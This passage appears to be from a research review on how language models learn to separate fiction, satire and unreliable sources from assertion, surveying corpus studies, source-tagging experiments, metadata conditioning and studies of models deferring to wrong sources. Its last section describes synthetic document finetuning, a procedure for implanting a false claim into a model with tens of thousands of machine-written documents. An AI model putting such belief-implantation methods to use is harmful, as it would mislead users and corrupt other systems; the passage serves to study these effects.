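Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the Gricean test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that crowd workers had written or labelled. The theory predicts that people will seldom add an entailed sentence, because it is redundant. But on four broad datasets, the models tended to give entailed sentences higher probabilities than other sentences. With its sign reversed, the test detected entailment well above chance, though imperfectly, and it usually worked better with better language models. For some narrower tests, such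 as inferences involving "and" and "or", the unreversed test worked better.

To find out why, they searched books, news, Wikipedia and other text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These made up 0.24% of the sentences sampled from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a news collection. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. The sign may be reversed because people often end an explanation by stating what follows from it. Systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

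The assumption that speakers are cooperative therefore fails even for ordinary non-fiction, although the statistics still carry information about meaning. The researchers needed labelled pairs to find out which way the test worked. A learner that had sorted novels from news reports by style alone would need similar help to know which of the two to trust.

### When two readings fit the text equally well

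Suppose a flood appears only in one novel and its reviews. One model treats the flood as true only in the story, and another treats it as a real event. Both can predict every sentence of the novel and its reviews equally well. They differ only on a plain question such as "Did a flood destroy the city in 1911?", to which the first answers no and the second answers yes. Because that question never occurs in the training data, the two models can have the same training loss.

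More copies of the novel wouldn't help, because both models predict them equally well. Which model the learner settles on then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The network's design and the training method both shape this bias.

The problem also arises outside fiction. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that language models with the same or nearly the same test loss can behave very differently, for example when extending a rule to new cases or when finetuned. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports pairs of models with the same architecture and pretraining loss, one of which did better on later tasks.

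Two models can also differ in practice if the text that would separate them is merely rare. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's entailment test depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice. People seldom do this, so a model can estimate that probability badly with hardly any effect on its average loss. Similarly, getting a handful of plain questions about the flood wrong would add little to a model's loss.

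Other text sometimes separates the two readings indirectly. If the training data includes detailed histories of the city that never mention a flood, a model that treats the flood as real should have a higher loss on those histories, unless it has some other way to predict the omission. A model may also learn from thousands of novels that newspapers rarely mention the events in them, and apply this pattern to a new novel, but the loss on the older novels doesn't guarantee that it will. An obscure or invented town may have no histories to compare with the novel. A developer could add a label saying that the story is fictional, although in training experiments, models have been able to learn a claim without its label.

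*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) bears on whether models have a general tendency to favour truth. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one from an error generator, with nothing to mark which was which. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every incorrect one the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

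When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it slightly favoured the correct solutions. Smaller models showed no such preference on the same data. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, and 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, also scored close to 50%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. In one exception, models somewhat favoured the truth over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

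The invented events in a novel usually fit together, so they are more like a consistent false rule than random errors. If the results carry over, a model won't reject a novel's flood just because it is false. But the experiments used small models and arithmetic, so this is a large extrapolation, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The experiments also left out titles, datelines and other cues to the source, so they show what happens when a learner has no way to infer the hidden variable.

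A developer could instead try to build the distinction into the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting most text as a record of who said what. "A flood destroyed the city in 1911" would become a statement that a certain author wrote those words in a certain book, which is true whether or not there was a flood. The claim itself would become a separate hidden variable, to which the system assigns a probability, and users could ask about it directly.

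This would prevent the two readings from sharing one sentence, but the system would still have to estimate how probable the flood was. During training, it would have to treat "there was a flood" as one possible explanation of why the author wrote the sentence, along with others such as "the author made it up". The proposal doesn't yet include a finished method for converting the text. A converter that recorded the novelist as having asserted that there was a flood, rather than as having written the words, would already have mistaken fiction for assertion.

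Bengio and colleagues assume that explanations in terms of facts will tend to prevail because one fact can explain what many sources say, though they say researchers still need to test this. That helps with an event such as a real flood, which leaves several independent records. But a claim that appears only in one novel has a single source, and the author's imagination explains it just as well as a fact would.

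## How much fiction and satire training data holds, and what fiction adds

### Books

In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Later that year, Google trained BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia, with about one word from a novel for every three from Wikipedia. Edwin Roland and Richard Jean So, who tell this history in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, call BERT's combination of fiction and non-fiction "a striking historical accident". BookCorpus happened to be available, and it contained whole texts with their sentences in order.

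Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original BookCorpus files and found only 7,185 different books among the advertised 11,038, because 2,930 books appeared more than once. Writers had published the books for free on Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Romance made up 26% of the collection, fantasy 14% and a folder of vampire stories 5%. These shares are approximate, since they count the duplicates and rely on the site's own genre labels, but BookCorpus clearly contained very little non-fiction. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) still uses it for further training on stories.

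Later book collections are more mixed. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. The share was similar among the copyrighted books at the National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) counted 5.3 billion words of fiction and 12.4 billion of non-fiction in those books. They used a classifier with 98% accuracy where the catalogue gave no genre, so this is one of the more trustworthy counts.

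### Web pages

Most training text now comes from the web, where pages rarely carry a genre label. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats. Creative writing, which they define as short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9%, or nearly 4 billion tokens.

To get this figure, the researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label about 100,000 pages, then trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. On pages that Llama labeled with high confidence, the classifier gave the same label 92% of the time, and 81% in its worst category. But these percentages only measure how often the two models agree. If Llama mislabeled an invented memoir as a personal blog, the classifier would learn the same mistake.

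*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled collection of 24 trillion tokens, also uses language models rather than people to check its labels. The labelling model's agreement with these models was 0.86 for the type of document but only 0.52 for technical correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some categories that sound like fiction contain mostly other kinds of text. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger English web collection, sorted by register, a linguist's term for a type of text tied to a situation. It lists 545 billion tokens of "narrative", of which 404 billion carry the narrower label "news". It also lists 20 billion tokens of lyrics and poems, but gives no separate figure for novels and short stories.

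None of these counts has a category for satire, and none could capture a sarcastic reply in a sincere discussion. Wettig and colleagues give each page a single label, so a thread that mixes advice, jokes, trolling and role-play counts as a comment section. Comment sections make up 8.3% of their corpus, more than four times as much as creative writing. Their "audio transcript" format includes both court hearings and films, so sworn testimony and actors' lines fall into the same category. Hypotheticals are also scattered through academic papers and blogs. The 1.9% is therefore an estimate for literary writing only, and the share of all non-assertoric text must be higher by an unknown amount.

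Conversations with chatbots involve far more fiction than web pages do. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 34% of 573,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, included a request for fiction. The researchers read 300 conversations and found that 97% of those their classifier had marked as fiction were labelled correctly. Their definition of fiction is broad, covering any content "not grounded in real-world facts". Training a model on such conversations would add a lot of fiction to its data.

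### Recognising fiction from its wording

Searle argued that no textual property makes something fiction, but many properties are good evidence of it. An early demonstration, Andrew Piper's "Fictionality" (2016), used counts of words in psychological categories to detect fiction in fairly small collections of historical texts.

Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, extended the work to more kinds of writing. They measured how often broad classes of words, such as body parts and verbs of perception, appeared in each text, and trained classifiers on these frequencies. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of fiction that a classifier finds with the share of its "fiction" labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The score was 0.97 for books published since 2001, 0.96 for separating first-person fiction from memoirs, and 0.89 for single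 pages from a large library collection. Words about bodies, touch and what people see and hear tend to be more common in fiction.

Even short extracts were enough for fairly good guesses. A version of BERT that Piper and Zhou finetuned for the task scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages.

The classifiers were much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of fiction. One trained on contemporary books recognised only about two-thirds of 100 short stories by GPT-4 as fiction. Piper and Zhou then asked GPT-4 for made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters, and no physical descriptions. The classifier recognised none of them, but one trained on folk tales instead of modern fiction recognised nearly all of them. The stories still contained signs that they were fiction, but these differed from the signs that separate modern novels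 from biographies.

Some of the high scores may also have little to do with fiction. A classifier separated fan fiction from true Reddit stories almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but the two come from different websites and cover different subjects, so it could do well just by telling the websites apart.

A large language model can use many more cues than these classifiers, including titles, plots and names it has met elsewhere, so the results should be read as a lower limit on how well fiction can be recognised from its wording. They suggest that most fiction is easy to recognise, and that the difficult cases are texts written like non-fiction or in a genre that is rare in the training data.

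### Recognising satire

Satire is harder to detect because satirists often imitate news reports. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, tested ten small models on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts. Half the titles had the label "satire/parody", and the rest were misleading or manipulated content. The best model was right 87.6% of the time, though the titles averaged only 83 characters. But the models had to tell satire from deception, not from honest reporting. Abdalla, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Multilingual and Bilingual Models for Satirical News Detection*, compared satire with truthful news. Their best F1 score in English was 0.80, from a 13-billion-parameter chat model prompted to reason step by step, and much stronger models now exist.

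Where satire is rare, a filter that was right 87.6% of the time would flag mostly non-satirical text. If 1% of titles were satirical, the filter would wrongly flag about 14 titles for each satirical one it caught.

Short comments are harder still. In *Deceptive Humor* (2025), models graded how satirical a comment was, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The best of the nine baseline models was right 42% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. One model gave the lowest grade to a highly satirical comment about nudity being "the new immunity booster". A reader has to know what people were claiming about immunity at the time to see the joke.

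### Two BERT models

To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. They trained the first only on Wikipedia and the second on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, about the same proportions as in the original BERT. Unlike a chatbot, BERT learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Roland and So tested both versions on this task, using 100,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that they had kept out of the training data.

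The Wikipedia model correctly predicted 65% of the hidden words, with an average loss of 1.72, and the mixed model 63%, with an average loss of 1.88. This gap is unsurprising, since a quarter of the mixed model's training text was unlike the test. But the mixed model was consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Besides "you" and "could", these included other pronouns, such as "she" and "him", as well as "would", "know", "want", "say" and "eyes". They also included "scorer" and the pound sign, which have no obvious connection with novels.

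The mixed model did worse on many proper names. "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind the other model. Roland and So point out that a name seems to refer to somebody outside the text, while a pronoun refers to somebody the text has already introduced. They think the model learned from novels to keep track of people within a text. But the mixed model was also trained on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia, and so saw fewer mentions of real people. Because both models had the same total amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the novels themselves did any harm or only replaced Wikipedia text that would have helped.

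On novels that neither model had trained on, the mixed model correctly predicted 66% of the words and the Wikipedia model 54%. Roland and So measured a gain of 1.03 bits per word, so the mixed model typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia model did. They then examined the passages with the largest gains, one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story.

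Roland and So also generated sentences from both models. The Wikipedia model's output resembled encyclopedia entries. About half of the mixed model's sentences included dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. A model can evidently invent facts without any novels in its training data, since one of the Wikipedia model's sentences describes elections in British India in 1902 to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, which first met in 1952.

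The experiment is a clean comparison that would be very expensive to run with a current model. The standard BERT has 110 million parameters, and 2 billion words is less than a thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining. A current model can learn how people use "you" and "could" from billions of words of online comments, so novels probably make less difference to it. Roland and So didn't ask their models questions, so the results don't show whether novels make a model more likely to present fiction as fact.

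### Larger models

De la Rosa and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 7-billion-parameter models. They took a model trained on Norwegian and other text, continued its training on different sets of books and newspapers, and tested the resulting models on 28 tasks. Non-fiction books raised the average score by 3.2% and newspapers by 6.4%. Fiction was the only set to lower it, by 1.4%, though it also led to more varied writing. The fiction set was less than half the size of the non-fiction set, so it was repeated more often in the same amount of training, which may have affected the result. The tasks covered skills such as translation and reading comprehension. De la Rosa and colleagues say a fair test of fiction would need new benchmarks, for example for creative writing and understanding plots.

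Myntti and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and on working out whom a pronoun refers to, but barely beat guessing on a set of difficult science questions. The pronoun result resembles Roland and So's. But the narrative register is mostly news and blogs, so the benefit may come from writing about people, real or fictional.

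*Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models were worse at predicting text when their further training left out Books3, the book collection that Reisner examined. The paper suggests that expert authors write well-structured text. Since Books3 contains both fiction and non-fiction, the result doesn't show how much the novels contributed.

### What filters remove

Developers usually filter web text for quality before training. One common filter, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages that look educational. Another, from a project called DCLM, keeps pages that resemble a set of good examples. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), these examples were instructions with responses and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues measured how the two filters changed their corpus, as a percentage of tokens:

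| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

The DCLM filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing, leaving more creative writing than news in the data. A developer could choose this filter for its benchmark scores without intending to add any fiction.

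Quality filters generally don't test for sincerity or truth. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reproduces the instructions that human labellers followed for one such filter, which define high-quality text as grammatical, coherent, well written and useful, and automatically rate anything lewd or profane as low quality. Under these rules, a polished hoax could pass, while an explicit romance novel or a foul-mouthed satire would fail. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes another common approach, in which developers train filters to find text that resembles books and Wikipedia. If the books include novels, such a filter may favour fiction.

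Some developers select training data by genre. The team behind 1.5-Pints, a small model, kept only non-fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. But they also included a second collection with both fiction and non-fiction to give the model "creativity and strong language capabilities", according to the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024).

The case for removing fiction looks strongest on standard benchmarks. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would work best for two popular tests of knowledge and common sense, creative writing fell to 0.3% of the mix. But neither test involves writing a story, and users requested that sort of writing in a third of the WildChat conversations. Without fiction, a model would have less practice with dialogue and with what characters want and believe, and it would probably write less varied prose.

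Removing fiction would also do little about other non-assertoric text. A filter could delete most novels and short stories because they are easy to recognise, though it would probably delete some memoirs too. It would miss most sarcastic comments, unmarked hypotheticals and deadpan satire, whose force is hardest to infer. Developers who want to keep the benefits of fiction could instead leave it in and mark each document with its source during pretraining.

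## Training experiments on learning which sources to believe

Marking documents with their source helps only if a model learns from the marks which sources to believe. In 2023 two groups tested this by finetuning models on invented sources, and a third tested whether models already sort real speakers by how truthful they are. The models they used are now far out of date, but later work has built on all three studies.

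### Reliable and unreliable tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) finetuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the data, they replaced the person's name with an alias, a random string of letters. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

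Separate documents defined the aliases. Each definition was a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings too, so the model couldn't have learned their meaning in pretraining.

The first stage of finetuning used two tags, one always reliable and the other always unreliable. If the reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. The unreliable tag might link abc to Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Each tag covered about 1,000 people. The model trained on five of the six questions about each person, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing.

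In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on about 320 new definitions with each tag and no questions. Nothing in this data contradicted any definition, so a model that ignored the tags would have learned both sets equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the reliable tag's definitions more often than the unreliable tag's. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

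The training loss alone would not have revealed this difference. Within each stage, the loss on the definitions was nearly identical for both tags. The loss on the first-stage training questions also looked the same for both groups of people, although the model did better on the held-out questions about people with reliable definitions. So a model can predict two sources equally well and still rely on only one of them when answering later questions.

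The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a very small model may not have learned that Socrates never lived in the UK, and so can't detect that a definition is wrong. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, using questions about films and books, and a weaker effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

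The second stage also included definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. Learning to discount the unreliable tag would explain the gap between the two familiar tags, but not this result, which the researchers can't explain either. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Still, the anomaly gives little reason to expect that a model will be wary of a source it hasn't seen before, such as a new hoax site.

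### What the tag changes

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When each tag was right for half of the people, the model ignored the tags. When the tags correctly indicated accuracy for 95% of people, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training questions contradicted the false definitions. If this carries over to real text, a model would be more likely to absorb a largely invented article such as "Jimmy's World" if it appeared in a trusted newspaper, even if other documents contradicted it.

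Putting the tag at the end of the definition eliminated the difference between the tags on direct questions about names and reduced it on the ordinary questions. A tag at the end comes too late to affect how the model predicts the name. Labeling a story as fiction on its title page may therefore affect what a model learns more than a note at the end would, though the definitions in this experiment were only a few words long.

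To test whether the model remembered its sources, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. As the model processed a question about an alias, the probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced that alias, except when the alias had come before the tag. The probe's failure suggests that the tag probably affects how the model stores the definition, rather than the model recalling the source later and then deciding whether to believe it. A model that has kept a claim but not its source presumably can't reconsider the claim if the source turns out to be a hoax, as a person could.

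Their preferred explanation is that, after the first stage, a weight update that makes a reliable definition more likely may also tend to improve the answers about that alias. They measured the directions of these updates and found them better aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. They don't consider this conclusive, and they name the artificial data as another limitation.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reported a much larger effect from a similar experiment. Researchers finetuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when the unsourced descriptions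 had agreed with TechNews for all 40 chatbots, and 92% of the time when they had agreed for about three-quarters of them. The model therefore usually gave the more reliable outlet's description, rather than dividing its answers in proportion to the outlets' reliability. However, this test only required the model to repeat a description. Early attempts to get a model to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

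*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both results as inference to an explanation, in which the model infers a source's reliability because that reliability explains the rest of its data. This resembles the hidden-variable account of learning from text, with reliability as the hidden variable.

### The persona hypothesis

Invented tags are much simpler than real sources, and no real source is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and never mention the climate. To learn what truthful text has in common, a model would have to connect sources that are reliable on different subjects.

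Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn which sources to believe by grouping speakers. The BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model can treat them as members of one cluster, or persona. The model infers which persona would have written a prompt and continues in the same way. According to the hypothesis, this works only if truthful speakers in the training data share recognisable features.

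Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave the questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score was about 65%, but it fell to chance level when the probe was given only the instruction that preceded every question. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest subject categories, so it wasn't just detecting which subjects Alpaca handled well. Since Alpaca hadn't yet written an answer, the probe must have relied on something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

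They then finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise. Using a fifth of the data worked as well as using all of it, which suggests that the finetuning brought out a distinction the model had already learned.

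The rise from 39% to 74% probably overstates how much more truthful the model became. An automatic grader produced those figures, and when the researchers graded the answers themselves, the increase was from 32% to 58%. They also point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model can improve by learning to reject whatever the question assumes. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31%, a change too large to be noise, so there is stronger evidence that falsehood generalises than that truthfulness does.

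### Speakers in an arithmetic experiment

Joshi and colleagues couldn't change who had written Alpaca's pretraining data, so they created a set of equations for which they controlled all the speakers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a speaker applying it to 3 and 2 might get 5 or 1. Every equation began with a symbol for its speaker. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. The researchers trained a four-layer network from scratch on these equations.

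The main test used seven speakers and four operators. In the training data, three speakers used all four operators and the other four used only three. The researchers checked how the model would complete those four speakers' equations with the operator they hadn't used. In one version, two of the first three speakers were truthful about every operator and the third was untruthful about every one. The model then continued each of the other speakers' pattern, truthful or untruthful, with the missing operator.

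In the other version, each fully observed speaker was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between speakers. The true meaning of every operator still appeared in the data, but no group of speakers was truthful in general. The model no longer generalised in any clear pattern. It predicted that the most truthful newcomer would be wrong about the fourth operator, apparently because the most similar speaker in the training data was wrong about it too.

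This result limits what more training data could achieve, because true statements about every subject aren't enough if the people who make them have nothing in common. The result may also be a problem for fiction. Novelists have a lot in common, so a model could learn a convincing "novelist" persona whose statements about invented events are as consistent as a reporter's.

Probes also showed that the network computed both the true and the false answer, whoever the speaker was, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that it then picks the one that fits the speaker. A larger model might similarly represent both a novel's version of events and the historical one. However, the network received a symbol naming each speaker, whereas a model reading unsigned text has to infer the speaker from the words.

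### Evidence from later models

The persona hypothesis leaves open whether models track truth or a style that goes with it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network on artificial symbols, and it learned to separate reliable from unreliable texts without any stylistic cues. The same happened when they replaced the symbols with simple factual sentences. With the symbols, networks learned the distinction even when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

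They also argued that false statements cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled 2.1% of events "certain-false", and two events from the same article shared this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so a truthful report that there was no flood adds to the count. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not that false assertions do.

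*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) raises a doubt about larger models. Researchers showed models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As pretraining went on, the models didn't steadily improve but switched back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true.

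Finished models also make poor use of what they have learned about real publications. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news outlet gave a different figure, and asked again. The 132 outlets varied in reliability and popularity. How much the models changed their answers was almost unrelated to an outlet's reliability. Popularity had about twice as much influence, but its effect was also small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. Asking a model to rate the source before answering helped somewhat.

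Models respond more when the prompt states how good a source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that false claims from apparently credible sources, such as an expert or several sources in agreement, swayed models far more often than a user's own opinion did. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma adopted a source's wrong answers 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Models may therefore be able to use a stated reliability even when they can't estimate one for a named newspaper.

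Models can fail to account for a source's reliability even when the prompt states it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes tests in which Gemma and Qwen moved towards a source's answer to a multiple-choice question, although the prompt said the source was 0% reliable. They should have moved away from that answer, because a source that is never right must be wrong about it.

All these tests put the source in the prompt, so they limit how far the older studies' findings apply without contradicting them. A model could learn less from an unreliable website during training and still give it too much weight when a user quotes it.

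### Adding the source during pretraining

The 2023 experiments used small finetuning sets, but Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried source labels in pretraining, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

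A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on text labeled with the name of its source website, matched an ordinary model's average score on ten tests with a third less training data. Website names could also steer the finished model. It scored 7.3 percentage points higher on a test of common sense when the questions were preceded by the name of a trivia site than by the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

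One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, so this study did measure truthfulness, though only in a limited sense. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Training text | Without source names | With source names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
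| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The 1.6-billion-parameter models improved on all three collections of web text, but the models of other sizes did slightly worse. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because on models this small a better TruthfulQA score doesn't reliably mean that the model knows more or chooses its sources better. When Gao and colleagues kept the source names until the end of training, the TruthfulQA score rose to 41.0 while the average over all ten tests fell from 55.7 to 50.3. The ordinary model's TruthfulQA score was also higher early in training than at the end.

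Replacing every domain name with a random string worked just as well on average. The names evidently helped by marking which documents belonged together, whatever the names meant. This agrees with the tag experiments, in which random strings were enough. The gain in efficiency is therefore no evidence that the model had learned which sites to believe.

Domain names vary in how well they show whether a text is sincerely asserted. The fifth most common domain in the DCLM data was fanfiction.net, and that name is a very good sign that a page is fiction. But reddit.com hosts sincere advice, jokes and role-play, and a newspaper's domain hosts satirical columns as well as news reports.

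Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested whether labelling training text speeds up training. Only full web addresses did, and only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Coarse scores for educational quality didn't, and neither did labels for topic and format, which used Wettig and colleagues' categories, including creative writing. But the topic and format labels did help to steer what the model wrote. The training text had passed the FineWeb-Edu filter for educational content, so it probably contained too little fiction to show what a fiction label can do.

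Later that year, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, got better results with more detailed labels. With quality scores given to one decimal place, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, and with free-form descriptions of topic and format it needed 80 billion. Neither study tested for truthfulness.

Source labels may also make models worse at handling short unlabeled texts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models with labels that identified the grammar. They then tested all the models without labels. Given the first five symbols of a string, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols,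 the two did about equally well. The models that had relied on labels were worse at inferring the grammar from only a few symbols.

If natural language behaves similarly, a model that learned to recognise fiction from labels could become worse at recognising an unlabelled joke of one or two sentences. Many questions to chatbots are also short and unlabelled. Half of the training strings in this experiment had no label, so mixing in some unlabelled text may not be enough to prevent this.

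### From reliability to force

Nearly all these experiments concern reliability, which is different from force because an unreliable source still asserts things, while a novelist telling a story doesn't. The two are easy to confuse. In one experiment, for example, Joshi and colleagues held back a group of TruthfulQA questions they called "falsehoods", which combined conspiracies and misinformation with myths and fairy tales.

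The difference may not matter for some purposes. If the events in an obscure novel never help a model predict any other text, the model could learn to absorb less from novels, just as Pythia absorbed less from text with the unreliable tag. It would then be less likely to repeat an invented flood as fact.

The events in a famous novel help a model predict other text. For example, the claim that Dr. Watson got married agrees with thousands of plot summaries, reviews and fan encyclopedias. Pythia was trained to predict text, and by that measure the Sherlock Holmes stories are an excellent source, so a model should learn their claims. It also has to learn that these claims are true only within the stories, which a single scale from unreliable to reliable can't express.

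Reliability also tends to belong to a speaker, but force can change from one text to the next. Iris Murdoch wrote both philosophy and novels. A model that rated her reliability by how often her sentences matched other records might treat her philosophy as unreliable because of her novels, or treat her novels as factual because of her philosophy. Labelling each book separately would avoid this, but a single label would not work for a historical novel that puts invented people in accurately described streets.

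Irony is an even worse fit because an ironist's literal words can be strong evidence for the opposite view, whereas a source that is often wrong just deserves less weight. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is the source labelled 0% reliable in the prompt, and both models still shifted their answers towards that source's.

A more direct test could add a third tag to the experiment with aliases, with definitions that agree only with questions about a particular story. A model that had learned something like force would use those definitions only when a question was about the story, while a model that had learned only reliability would give them the same weight for every question.

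## Training experiments on texts labelled false or fictional

Since 2025, researchers have finetuned models on texts with plain-English warnings that the content is false or fictional. For most claims, the warnings did little to stop the models from treating the claims as true. The warnings should have been easier to use than the tags in the experiments on source reliability, because those tags were random strings whose meanings the models had to learn from the data, whereas the models could already read English.

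### How researchers implant a false claim

These experiments use synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers finetune a model on many machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to study how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. "Belief" here means only the model's tendency to answer and reason as if the claim were true.

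Their procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. Another language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and proposes, writes and revises specific documents of each type. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. The web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

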